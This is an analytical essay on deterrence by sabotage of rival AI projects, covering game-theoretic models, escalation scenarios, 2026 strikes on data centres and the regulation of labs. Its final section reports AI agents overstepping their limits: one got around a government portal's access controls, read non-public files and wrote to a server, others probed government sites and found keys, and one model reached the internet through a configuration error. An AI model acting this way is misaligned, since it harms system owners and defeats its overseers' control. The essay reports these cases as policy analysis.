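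The threshold matters most in a crisis. An ambiguous warning might reduce a government's confidence that its rival will hold back from 90 percent to 70 percent. If the victim's result is 0, the government should still wait. If the result is −4, the same warning is enough to make it attack. The rival can work this out too, and may become less confident in the government as a result. Fearon thinks a nuclear first strike is more likely to come from reciprocal fears of this kind, during an intense crisis or at the start of a war, than from a plan made in calmer times.

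If striking a rival that waits were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both governments strike and get only 1. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Later versions of the model add "wonder weapons", repeated play and possible pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition fiercer and less stable.

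Reassurance can work in the game in the table, because a government that trusts its rival wants to wait. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would strike even a rival it trusted completely, so only a change in the payoffs would help, such as an agreement to share the benefits of AI or a penalty for attacking. A model can't establish which game governments are in, because its result depends on the payoffs its author chose. The RAND model does show that sabotage can arise without a formal doctrine, as the equilibrium between two states that are only trying to grow faster.

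Preventive and pre-emptive motives can also feed each other. In the table's example, if the rival is ahead, continued peace may be worth less to the government each year. If its value to the government falls from 4 to 3.5, the government should wait only if it is at least 67 percent sure that its rival will wait too. At 3.25 the threshold is 80 percent. Below 3, the government does better to strike preventively even if it has no fear of attack. The rival still gets 4 from peace and would like to wait, but it can see that the government is about to strike, which gives it a pre-emptive reason to strike first.

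### What an attack on a data centre destroys

The Center for AI Safety compares a bid for dominance under MAIM to a first strike under MAD. But under MAIM, the deterring state makes the first physical attack, and the question is whether the victim could still hit back.

In most cases, the victim could still retaliate. A saboteur who corrupts a training run or cuts the power to a data centre does not affect the victim's missiles, submarines or hackers, so the victim can sabotage the attacker's projects the next day almost as well as it could have the day before. This corresponds to the version of the game in which the victim gets 1, and neither side has much reason to rush. Sabotaging an AI project is therefore mainly preventive, since it may slow the rival's future growth but does not disarm the rival now.

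Access to computer networks is a partial exception, because a government that has secretly broken into a rival's data centre loses that access if the rival finds the weakness and repairs it. A state about to attack would probably search its own networks first, since it would expect retaliation. Its rival might then lose its best means of reply, so a state that relied on a few hidden entry points would have a reason to use them early. Fearon describes an opposing effect in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Governments that suspect intruders in their own military systems can't be sure that a complex operation will work, and if both sides have this doubt, they may be slower to start one.

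The more serious exception arises if the AI is itself the means of attack. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes an imagined state with millions of drones, each piloted by an exceptionally skilled AI, and enough AI codebreakers to overwhelm any rival's cyber defences. If those systems ran in a few large data centres, destroying the data centres would disarm the state. The victim's result in the game would fall from 1 towards −4, and both states would have a reason to strike first. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI's models did the hacking, makes this less hypothetical than it was when Hendrycks and his colleagues published their proposal.

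States are also using AI more in their existing forces. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British government, warns that attacks that disrupt or manipulate military AI could undermine strategic stability, and notes that researchers have paid little attention to the problem. If a ministry of defence runs its targeting or logistics on the same computers that a company uses for research, a rival that wants only to stop the research may also disable part of the armed forces, and the victim could reasonably take this for the start of a war.

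The commentary from the Institute for Law & AI also considers whether the first country to reach AGI might launch a war of conquest before its rivals could reach it too. The commentary calls such an attack pre-emptive, though it would be preventive. Mueller likewise thinks that a state with AGI might attack to preserve its advantage. Nuclear weapons are the main deterrent both in this case and in that of a disarming strike. Fearon argues that an attack on command systems would disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered.

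Even certain retaliation may not deter a state that is behind in an AI race. Mueller, citing Rehman and others, says the loser in such a race might gladly trade its rook for its opponent's queen. If each side destroys the other's best data centre, the leader loses its lead, while the follower loses only a project that was going to come second. Retaliation confined to AI would therefore do little to deter the follower, which has the stronger motive to attack.

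### Why protecting a project can bring an attack forward

MAIM leaves AI projects exposed much as MAD leaves cities exposed, and it lets states protect the hackers and missiles that threaten those projects. The two arrangements are alike as long as the exposed asset is not also the weapon. If AI becomes the weapon, MAIM requires states to leave their own forces vulnerable, the condition nuclear strategists tried hardest to avoid. Spreading the AI across many sites would restore a second-strike capability but also make the project harder to sabotage.

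The more immediate difficulty arises when a state starts to protect its project. For example, a government might see a 30 percent chance that a rival's project is a bid for dominance, which it counts as a loss of 100. An attack would have an 80 percent chance of success but would bring a loss of 20, mainly because of the risk of escalation. Attacking at once would avoid an expected loss of 24, for an average net gain of 4. If the government could instead wait a year and find out for certain what the project is, it would attack only if the project were a bid for dominance, and its average net gain would be 18.

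| State of the rival's project | Attack now | Wait a year, then attack only a confirmed bid |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed throughout | 4 | 18 |
| Exposed now, underground within the year | 4 | 0 |
| Already underground | −14 | 0 |

In the middle row, an attack would succeed only 20 percent of the time once the project is underground, and would no longer be worthwhile. The government has to attack now or give up the option, and attacking now is slightly better, even though the project is probably harmless. In the last row it never attacks. Hardening protects a project once it is complete, but while the work is visible and unfinished, it gives rivals a reason to attack before it is done. The problem is worse for underground sites, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect to take several times as long to build as surface ones.

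Secrecy has a similar effect. The 18 in the first row comes entirely from what the government learns during the year. If the rival hides its work so well that the government would learn nothing in that time, waiting leaves it with the same gamble later, when the project is closer to completion. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore warn that an opaque and heavily hardened race would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation".

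RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a more favourable view of protection. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they call for the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient. In his earlier chapter, Mueller observed that most protective measures give a state little extra ability to attack anyone, so they should not make a rival feel much less secure. He also advised governments to reduce weaknesses that might tempt an adversary. This reasoning fits a rival that mainly fears being attacked. The same measures alarm a rival that fears being overtaken, because it worries about losing its last chance to stop the project.

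Mueller gives reasons to think China may not be the second kind. Its leaders might be content to let American companies develop AGI first and then use it better themselves, in which case an attack would ruin the research they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. A government with these views would want to spy on American projects and have little reason to care whether missiles could reach them.

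He also questions whether the United States could make itself vulnerable enough to reassure anyone. Its AI industry is large, has a lot of spare capacity, and is mostly privately owned. Many American projects may therefore already be closer to the last row of the table than to the first. If so, hardening them further would be less dangerous, because it would remove only the small opportunity for sabotage that remains. The threat of sabotage would also never have restrained those projects much.

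### Evidence from simulations

RAND built a game called Breakwater to study when competitors in the AI race would resort to preventive action, including cyberattacks and military force, to slow a rival down (*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, 2026). RAND also wanted to learn how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks that states will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. The concern includes attacks to secure a lead as well as attacks to keep a rival from reaching AGI first.

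RAND presents the results of the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, and they should be treated as no more than that. A few sessions can suggest which beliefs lead players towards an attack, but not how often a real government would order one, because players don't face the consequences of a war.

Another set of RAND exercises gives firmer evidence about beliefs, though it concerns American policy in general more than sabotage. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which participants advised the US government after the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, and that depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who believed AGI would give the first state to develop it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

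Those procedures also give people a chance to notice that an alarm is false. A government that believes it must attack within weeks will probably consult fewer people, hear fewer objections and rely more on its first assessment, which makes a mistaken attack more likely.

### Whether MAIM causes the instability or reveals it

Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race to superintelligence, not on MAIM. A fair test of their reply is to ask which dangers would remain if states ran the same race without a doctrine of sabotage.

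Several of the pressures to act first would clearly exist without a threat of sabotage. The commitment problem requires only that a state be about to become much stronger, and governments could misjudge each other's progress with or without such a threat. A race also creates pressure to cut corners. An article published by the Lowy Institute uses "preemption" to mean releasing an unfinished and unsafe AGI to keep a rival from releasing one first, which involves no attack. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND model the simpler choice of whether to speed up. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) reports their finding that both countries will accelerate if both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, a result that does not depend on sabotage.

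In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger says that the competition is about what states expect to happen, which leaves many opportunities for misunderstanding, and that some of the fear is self-induced. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja, since the fear comes from the race. But it also suggests that what experts tell governments can make the race more dangerous.

MAIM changes some of these dangers and adds at least one of its own.

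| Danger | Without MAIM | How MAIM changes it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival attacks because it expects to become powerless | Present in any race that one state might win | Eases it if exposed projects make restraint believable; worsens it if leaders become surer that the winner will dominate |
| A government attacks a harmless project | Present | Inspections would reduce mistakes; attack plans kept ready make it easier to act on one |
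| Hardening or secrecy brings an attack forward | Present if rivals already have plans to attack | Discourages hardening, but gives rivals more reason to treat it as hostile |
| A state attacks the forces that threaten its project | Slight | Gives the state a new motive |

If a government announces that its cyber command will disable any project that reaches intelligence recursion, a state close to recursion has a reason to disable the cyber command first. Mueller lists this kind of preemptive attack among the ways to protect an AI industry, but warns that it could start a major war. Without the threat, the state close to recursion would have little to gain by such an attack. A red line makes the problem worse because that state can then predict roughly when it would be attacked.

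Preparing for sabotage has a similar effect. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that cyber commands would look for ways into foreign data centres even without MAIM. But under MAIM, governments are meant to develop this ability further and let their rivals know about it. Anyone who finds the resulting malware on a data centre's computers will have trouble telling whether the intruder planted it to deter a recursion or to start a war.

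MAIM may also strengthen the beliefs that make preventive attack attractive. To persuade leaders to threaten sabotage, its supporters have to convince them that a rival with superintelligence would dominate the world, and that this could happen quickly. RAND's paper on preventive attack identifies almost the same beliefs as the most dangerous. Import AI describes a dilemma for everyone who advises governments on AI, since informing leaders about powerful AI may make them more likely to attack, yet leaving them uninformed seems absurd. Mueller advises a leading state with an insecure rival not to oversell the military potential of AGI, though he admits that governments have little say in the matter compared with companies that want investors. MAIM's supporters cannot easily follow that advice, because the threat makes sense only if the stakes are very high.

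However, a government without MAIM's lesser options might wait until only a war would stop its rival. Warnings and talks could correct some misjudgements before anyone attacked. The threat may also deter some bids for dominance, which would remove the strongest reason for a preventive attack. So Hendrycks and Khoja are right about where most of the danger comes from, but MAIM reduces that danger only if these benefits are larger than the dangers that the threat adds.

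Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes a pre-emptive strike from a military threat that enforces an agreement. He considers the line between them fine but critical. An enforcement threat refers to clear safety standards that a state has violated, whereas a pre-emptive strike becomes likely partly because no such standards exist. A fully developed MAIM, with agreed red lines and inspectors, would come close to enforcement. But in its early form, each government would decide for itself what counted as a violation.

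The early form of mutual sabotage deterrence needs no negotiation, so it would arrive before rivals agreed on red lines, inspections and limits on hardening. Until they agreed, they would face most of the added dangers with few of the measures meant to offset them.

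## How limited sabotage could grow into a wider conflict

A state that sabotages a rival's AI project cannot control how the rival responds. The response depends on what the rival believes about the attack, and the rival may be wrong about who carried it out or why.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose Russia, which cannot keep up in AI, decides to slow an American company's largest training run. Its hackers tamper with the software that handles faulty chips, so that chips in a Texas data centre fail more often. Hendrycks and colleagues class this kind of attack as covert. For several weeks the company's engineers blame the supplier and replace the chips. The episode could end there if they fix the fault without learning its cause, or if they find the hackers and quietly lock them out.

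Instead they find the intruder and call the government. The code resembles tools that Chinese hackers have used, and China has the most obvious motive. But under MAIM, any rival that considers a project too dangerous may act against it, so there are other suspects. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make attribution even harder, since it could imitate another country's coding style and habits of communication. Human hackers already do this. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea carried traces pointing to North Korea, and the US Justice Department later charged Russian military officers with the attack. Escalation could stop at this point if investigators had a few months to spare, because they might recognise the false trail. American officials could also ask Beijing, but China would deny the sabotage whether or not it was responsible.

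American leaders decide that waiting would invite more sabotage. They order a cyberattack on the power plant that supplies a Chinese data centre and regard it as a reply in kind. China's leaders know they did nothing, so to them the United States appears to have begun disabling Chinese AI. The blackout also reaches a nearby town and an air-defence radar, which the American planners had not intended. A milder reply, or a private message setting out the evidence, would have given Beijing a chance to correct the mistake.

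China now retaliates for an attack that it believes the United States launched. Russia, which was responsible, has gained the delay it wanted and has no reason to admit its role. Chinese hackers shut down two American data centres, one of which also runs logistics software for the US Navy. American commanders cannot tell whether this is retaliation over AI or the opening of a war over Taiwan. The main remaining barrier to escalation is the reluctance of both governments to move from hacking to missiles, which kill people and leave little doubt about who fired them. If that barrier fails, only the fear of nuclear war restrains them.

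Each government in the example replies about as strongly as it thinks the other side attacked. Four barriers stand between the faulty chips and the first missile: a quiet repair, a patient investigation, a milder reply, and reluctance to use physical force. If each stopped 70 percent of the attacks that reached it, fewer than 1 percent would get past all four. But fear weakens every barrier at once. If each stopped only 35 percent in a crisis, about 18 percent would get through.

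### Why hidden sabotage makes a poor signal

Hendrycks and colleagues say each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, but they also recommend cyberattacks that leave few overt signs and cause "minimal diplomatic fallout". These recommendations can conflict, because a threat deters only those who know about it and a covert attack usually stops working once the target discovers it.

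Deterrence and secrecy are compatible up to a point, because a government can announce that it will sabotage any intelligence recursion without saying how or when. But sabotage that the rival mistakes for a bug does not strengthen the threat, and it uses up a valuable way into the rival's network.

A state can weaken its ability to sabotage a rival's AI project by proving that ability in advance. It can test a missile in full view of its rivals without showing them how to stop it, but if it proved that it had broken into a data centre, it would probably lose that access.

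A threat that governments believe can lead them to make the opposite mistake, taking an ordinary breakdown for an attack. They will do this more often as the threat becomes better known. Suppose, with invented figures, that ordinary faults ruin one training run in ten and that sabotage always ruins a run. A government that thinks rivals sabotage 2 percent of its runs should put the chance that a particular failure was sabotage at about 17 percent. If a public threat convinces it that rivals sabotage 20 percent, the chance rises to about 71 percent, even though the evidence inside the data centre is the same.

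Secrecy may also help prevent escalation, however. The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rivals sometimes detect each other's covert operations and keep quiet about them so that neither leader faces public pressure to retaliate. Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft in the Korean War, and Washington knew but did not say so. This restraint depends on the rival government seeing the operation while its public does not. American pilots could see the aircraft attacking them, but a corrupted training run may go unnoticed by everyone, or a private company may discover it and tell the press before its government has chosen a response.

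### What research on cyberattacks has found

The example assumes that governments respond to a cyberattack with something at least as harsh, but much of the research suggests that they usually show more restraint.

*Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, 2019) reports a survey experiment in which Americans read about a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack on the United States. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack, even when they thought the damage was comparable. This supports Hendrycks's preference for hacking over missiles. But the respondents had no intelligence briefings and no responsibility for the outcome, and they were not judging an attack on a project that their government thought would decide who ruled the world.

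*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, used a wargame with 580 players to study decisions in a nuclear crisis. Versions of the game differed in whether a team had a cyber weapon that worked against the enemy's nuclear command systems and whether its own systems were vulnerable to one. Fear of being hacked did not push players into using nuclear weapons first. The researchers found more danger in overconfidence, since players who trusted their cyber weapon had an incentive to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Vulnerability also encouraged some players to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it.

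Under MAIM, states would build better cyber weapons while leaving their own AI projects exposed, which combines the two conditions in the game. The exposed systems would be research computers, so the comparison is close only where those computers also support the armed forces. Still, the result suggests that governments' fear is a poor measure of the danger, because a leader who is confident that a digital attack will work cleanly may be more likely to order one.

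In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue that cyber operations are badly suited to escalation. They examine real rivalries, including those of the United States with Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Hacking requires secrecy and long preparation, so a government that wants to retaliate at once may have nothing ready, and the effects of an attack are often limited and hard to predict. A cyber operation can even help calm a crisis by giving a leader an alternative to bombing. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off an airstrike, and American officials told reporters that the military had carried out a cyberattack instead.

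Iran's response to Stuxnet is probably the closest precedent for MAIM, because the worm damaged a programme that Iran's leaders valued highly. Many analysts regard later Iranian cyberattacks on American banks and on the Saudi oil company Aramco as part of that response. Those attacks were costly, but Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet.

This evidence suggests that hacking is unlikely to lead immediately to war, but it is a weaker guide to a conflict in which leaders think survival is at stake. Cyberattacks have rarely escalated partly because few have done lasting harm, and an attack mild enough for a great power to ignore would probably not stop its bid for dominance. Iran was also far weaker than the states that attacked it and had good reason to avoid a war, whereas the United States and China could each expect to do the other terrible damage.

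A developer can recover from a single act of sabotage, so a saboteur may have to attack repeatedly, and each attack adds to the risk of war. If each attack carried a 1 percent chance of starting a war, ten attacks on one training run would carry a chance of nearly 10 percent. A record of isolated incidents that ended without war can't rule out a 1 percent risk per attack, because almost all incidents would end that way even at that level of risk.

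### Attacks on data centres in 2026

States have now openly attacked commercial data centres with explosives. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). American and Israeli forces had already begun striking Iran. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

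An American military response to the data centre attacks is difficult to isolate because the United States was already at war with Iran. Neither AP nor Tom's Hardware reports an American strike made specifically in return for them. Iran kept adding to its targets. Its Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18 companies in late March, and a second AWS site in Bahrain was damaged in April. In July the Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles, in retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation, and the Bahrain service had already been offline for months. Even if the claim was false, the Guard was presenting an attack on a data centre as a fair response to an attack on a nuclear site, which an escalation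 ladder for AI would not predict.

The fighting between Russia and Ukraine shows a clearer sequence of attack and reply. On September 23, a Russian strike damaged a data centre in Kyiv and disrupted internet access for around 100,000 households. Between October 8 and 18, Ukrainian drones hit five Russian facilities: three belonging to the internet company Yandex, one that Sberbank was building, and one owned by the social media company VK. *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) quotes President Zelensky as saying, "We always respond in kind." It also quotes a pro-war Russian blogger who claimed that both countries had previously treated data centres as an informal red line. No official confirms this in the article, and Ukraine may have lacked a reason or the means to strike earlier.

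Russia seems to have misjudged the exchange. A former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business estimates that about 80 percent of Russian data centres are in or around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones. Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports that Ukraine keeps important data on servers in allied countries, while Russian law requires companies to store their data in Russia. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology, told the Kyiv Independent that the Russians "didn't think it would get that far, that fast".

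Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres also did the sort of damage that MAIM threatens, though as a side effect. The data centres housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which ran on American A100 chips that Russia will struggle to replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The piece predicts that the strikes will set back Russian AI but have little effect on the global race, because Russia was already years behind.

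Neither war shows what would happen if a state bombed a data centre in peacetime. Russia and Ukraine had been attacking each other's power stations and refineries for years, so data centres were only one more type of target. The historian O'Brien, in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects such attacks to spread to conflicts short of war as states learn how important the buildings are. That is a forecast, but the Ukrainian case suggests that once one side has attacked a type of target, the other will feel free to do the same on a larger scale.

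The attacks also led owners to protect their remaining sites. The UAE is considering breaking up its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus into a network of sites across the country, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Ukraine decided to strengthen the defences of its data centres, and a Russian governor proposed moving Russian data centres into disused open-pit mines. MAIM relies on AI projects staying vulnerable to attack, so carrying out the threat once may make later attacks harder.

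### Shared power and shared servers

Hendrycks and colleagues advise building data centres far from cities. This would protect homes from explosions and, if the site had its own power station, from blackouts, but it would not help a hospital whose patient records were stored on the servers.

The 2026 attacks show how far such damage can spread. The Yandex strikes interrupted payments, taxi services and access to personal data, and Hürriyet Daily News reports that arbitration courts had to postpone hearings. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres, but it lost three within four days. Amazon designs each region to survive the loss of one zone, but the drones disabled two of the three in the UAE, and several of the country's largest banks reported disruption. A saboteur trying to stop a well-protected AI project would probably need to disable several sites at once, which is the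 kind of attack backup systems handle worst.

An attack on a commercial data center can also be misread if armed forces use the site. Iran said it chose the Bahrain site because AWS ran American military work there. AWS would not comment, and a contractor for the US Air Force said that classified work stayed in American-only facilities, though contractors' data might have been affected. A government whose armed forces rent commercial servers has to consider, while those servers are down, whether the attacker meant to hit the company or the military. The attacker may not have known what else was running in the building.

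The legal status of data centres is also contested. Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, a Romanian account of a Politico report, cites the legal scholar Kubo Mačák as saying that a data centre is a military objective under the laws of war only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a concrete military advantage. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute thinks the recent attacks probably broke international law. Mehr News Agency's *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه*, an Iranian analysis, argues for a much looser test, under which a data centre loses its civilian immunity once its computing power serves both the economy and military aims. By that test nearly every large cloud site is a target, but a state that accepted the stricter one would see an attack on such a site as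 a crime against civilians. The two governments could then disagree about whether the attack was limited.

### Whether an agreed ladder would help

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that if states clarify the escalation ladder in advance, nobody will misread an act of sabotage and escalate needlessly. Russia's experience gives this some support, since Moscow might not have struck one data centre if it had known it would lose several of its own in return. A ladder can also help a leader who wants to stop, by providing a reply that both sides already regard as proportionate.

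The claim is much too strong for covert attacks. In the example that began in Texas, an escalation ladder agreed between Washington and Beijing would not have helped anyone find out that the hackers were Russian, or whether the first chips had failed by themselves. Both governments might have followed it and still disagreed about who had attacked first. Each would then have seen its own attack as settling the matter and the other's as a new provocation.

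An attack can also land on a different rung of the escalation ladder than the attacker chose. If hackers switch off a cooling system and the resulting fire kills two technicians, the state that ordered the cyberattack has carried out a lethal attack without intending to. An agreement could cover such accidents by ranking attacks by the harm they cause, but an attacker would then not know in advance which rung its attack would fall on.

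Publishing an escalation ladder may also make its lower rungs look permitted. Governments that expect no serious response to covert sabotage will probably carry out more of it, and each additional attack could be blamed on the wrong country.

Wildeford and Delaney mention a very different policy, in which a state commits in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage of its AI. They call this risky. It would be most dangerous after a mistaken attribution, because the state would have given up the smaller responses that leave time to discover the error. An agreed ladder is safer, but it works best for open attacks by a known attacker, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will mostly use hidden attacks.

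## Whether states can deter projects run by private companies

Hendrycks and colleagues address the threat of sabotage to governments, and MIRI likewise treats the American and Chinese governments as the parties that deter each other. But private companies build the most advanced AI. For a foreign threat to change what a company does, four things have to happen in turn:

1. The company's government hears the threat and believes it.
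2. That government has the power to restrain the company and wants to use it.
3. The company complies.
4. The rival can see that the company has complied.

The last step matters because a rival that cannot see compliance may sabotage a company that has already stopped.

### Washington and its companies

In the United States, a foreign warning can reach AI policymaking through a single official. In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). (The administration now says "super intelligence" for AI of every kind.) Clayton is therefore responsible both for telling Trump about a Chinese threat and for advising him on how to oversee AI companies.

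A Chinese threat of sabotage might not persuade Trump to show restraint. In late September he told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", and added, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports these remarks and says he believes fears about AI are overblown. He appears to see calls to slow down as attempts to take away his country's lead, and he would probably see a Chinese threat the same way.

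The US government does have power over AI companies. Its export controls led Anthropic to disable two models. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that AI companies also depend on Trump for large government contracts. Clayton said in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) that when Anthropic's agents submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department, officials told the company to help fix the affected systems and prevent a repeat. But none of these measures stopped a company from developing a more capable model.

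The White House accord of September 29 does not do so either. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, promising to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and report to an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. A company could keep all these promises and still begin an intelligence recursion, provided it monitored the process. The heads of some other large technology companies, including Microsoft, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

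Stronger rules may follow. The signatories accepted that their standards could later become law. Clayton's task force is considering mandatory incident reporting and has until February 1, 2027 to make its recommendations. Mandatory reporting would still be much weaker than a requirement to stop a project when ordered.

A government might not want to issue such an order. MIRI argues that because private firms drive AI development, leaders may come to see non-interference as the safe choice and let the firms continue, for fear that any intervention would spoil the country's chance of winning. The mandate of the Justice Department's new task force fits this attitude. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its duties include protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states and advising on proposals that promote innovation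 "without burdensome regulation". Officials with those instructions would more naturally treat a threat against OpenAI as a crime to prevent than as a reason to restrain the company.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not fill this gap. In their advice on preventing misuse, they doubt that traditional licensing suits AI developers and suggest making developers partly liable when someone uses their systems to cause great harm. Liability may make a company more careful, but it applies only after the harm has occurred. To respect a red line on recursion, a government would need the power to stop a project before it caused harm.

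### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has shown that a company can halt training quickly when it wants to. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In September it again stopped training its most capable models after one exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Anthropic also paused some training after incidents of its own.

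The published explanations of OpenAI's pauses do not include a foreign threat. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company said it wanted time to bring its monitoring, alignment and security up to the level its models required. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) ties the August announcement to the Hugging Face attack. The AP report in the Los Angeles Times also describes pressure from American lawmakers and technology experts. A government could have passed on a secret warning, but the incidents explain the pauses well enough without one.

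The pauses are therefore evidence that companies can comply, but not that they would do so for a foreign government. They also lasted only 25 days in total, though OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. MAIM would require restraint for years. Even so, OpenAI says that securing its research environments has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that accepted this burden to fix its own systems might be much less willing to accept it indefinitely while its competitors carried on.

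A government would have to restrain those competitors too. Arnold counted at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models. If each of 12 laboratories independently had a 95 percent chance of obeying an order, the chance that all of them obeyed would be only 54 percent. The government could concentrate on the few companies close to a recursion, but it would first have to identify them.

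A rival would also have struggled to follow the September pause from public sources. OpenAI said it resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That implies a start date of September 20, but the AP report dates the decision to halt to September 25. OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, 22 days after training had resumed. A foreign government that relied on company statements could have believed for those 22 days that the pause was still in effect, which is twice as long as the pause lasted. Spies might have learned of the restart sooner, but a threat backed only by public information would have been about three weeks out of date.

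### Beijing and its companies

China's government has more control over its companies. Arnold notes in AI Frontiers that leading Chinese firms must help the government whenever it asks. In November 2020, Chinese authorities halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the financial company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. If the government can do that to one of the country's most valuable companies, it can probably also stop an AI company's training run.

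Beijing may not want to restrain China's AI companies. Washington has not announced any threat of sabotage, and after years of American export controls, Chinese leaders could easily see a demand for restraint as another attempt to hold back their industry.

Beijing's power over companies would make a halt easier to enforce but harder to confirm. If a Chinese developer announced that it had stopped a project, American analysts would have to ask whether the state had told it to say so and moved the work elsewhere. Chinese companies' published models would not settle the question, because the work could continue on unpublished ones. American leaders would have more trouble making companies stop, but China would have a fair chance of finding out whether they had.

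### Agents that act without orders

Companies' AI agents can also do things that neither the company nor its government chose. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the system behind an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. In an internal test, OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to study public spending on medicine. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent got around the restrictions, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The Australian government said the agent had not accessed individual medical data.

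OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11 and notified Australia by writing to a public mailbox on September 10, 84 days after the breach happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, and that his government began investigating why its own systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". Governments usually judge a hostile act partly by its purpose, so an unintended one is harder to judge, as the title of the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* suggests.

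Australia is an American ally and learned of the breach from the company responsible. Suppose the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, and Chinese investigators had found the intruder in July. They would have seen software from a leading American company defeat access controls and leave files on a government server. If Beijing had complained, Washington and OpenAI could both have denied the intrusion in good faith, because OpenAI did not yet know about it. When the truth came out in September, the denial would have looked like a lie. If the agent had entered a Chinese AI laboratory instead, the intrusion would have resembled the espionage or covert sabotage on MAIM's escalation ladder.

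The agents that visited American government sites did less, but a suspicious government could find a purpose behind each act.

| Site | What the agents did | How a suspicious government might read it |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | OpenAI's agents copied public information and posted it elsewhere online | A rehearsal for moving data out |
| Department of Education | OpenAI's agents found developer keys for government data, but gathered only public information | A search for credentials before a deeper intrusion |
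| State Department | Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications | A test of how officials screen visitors |

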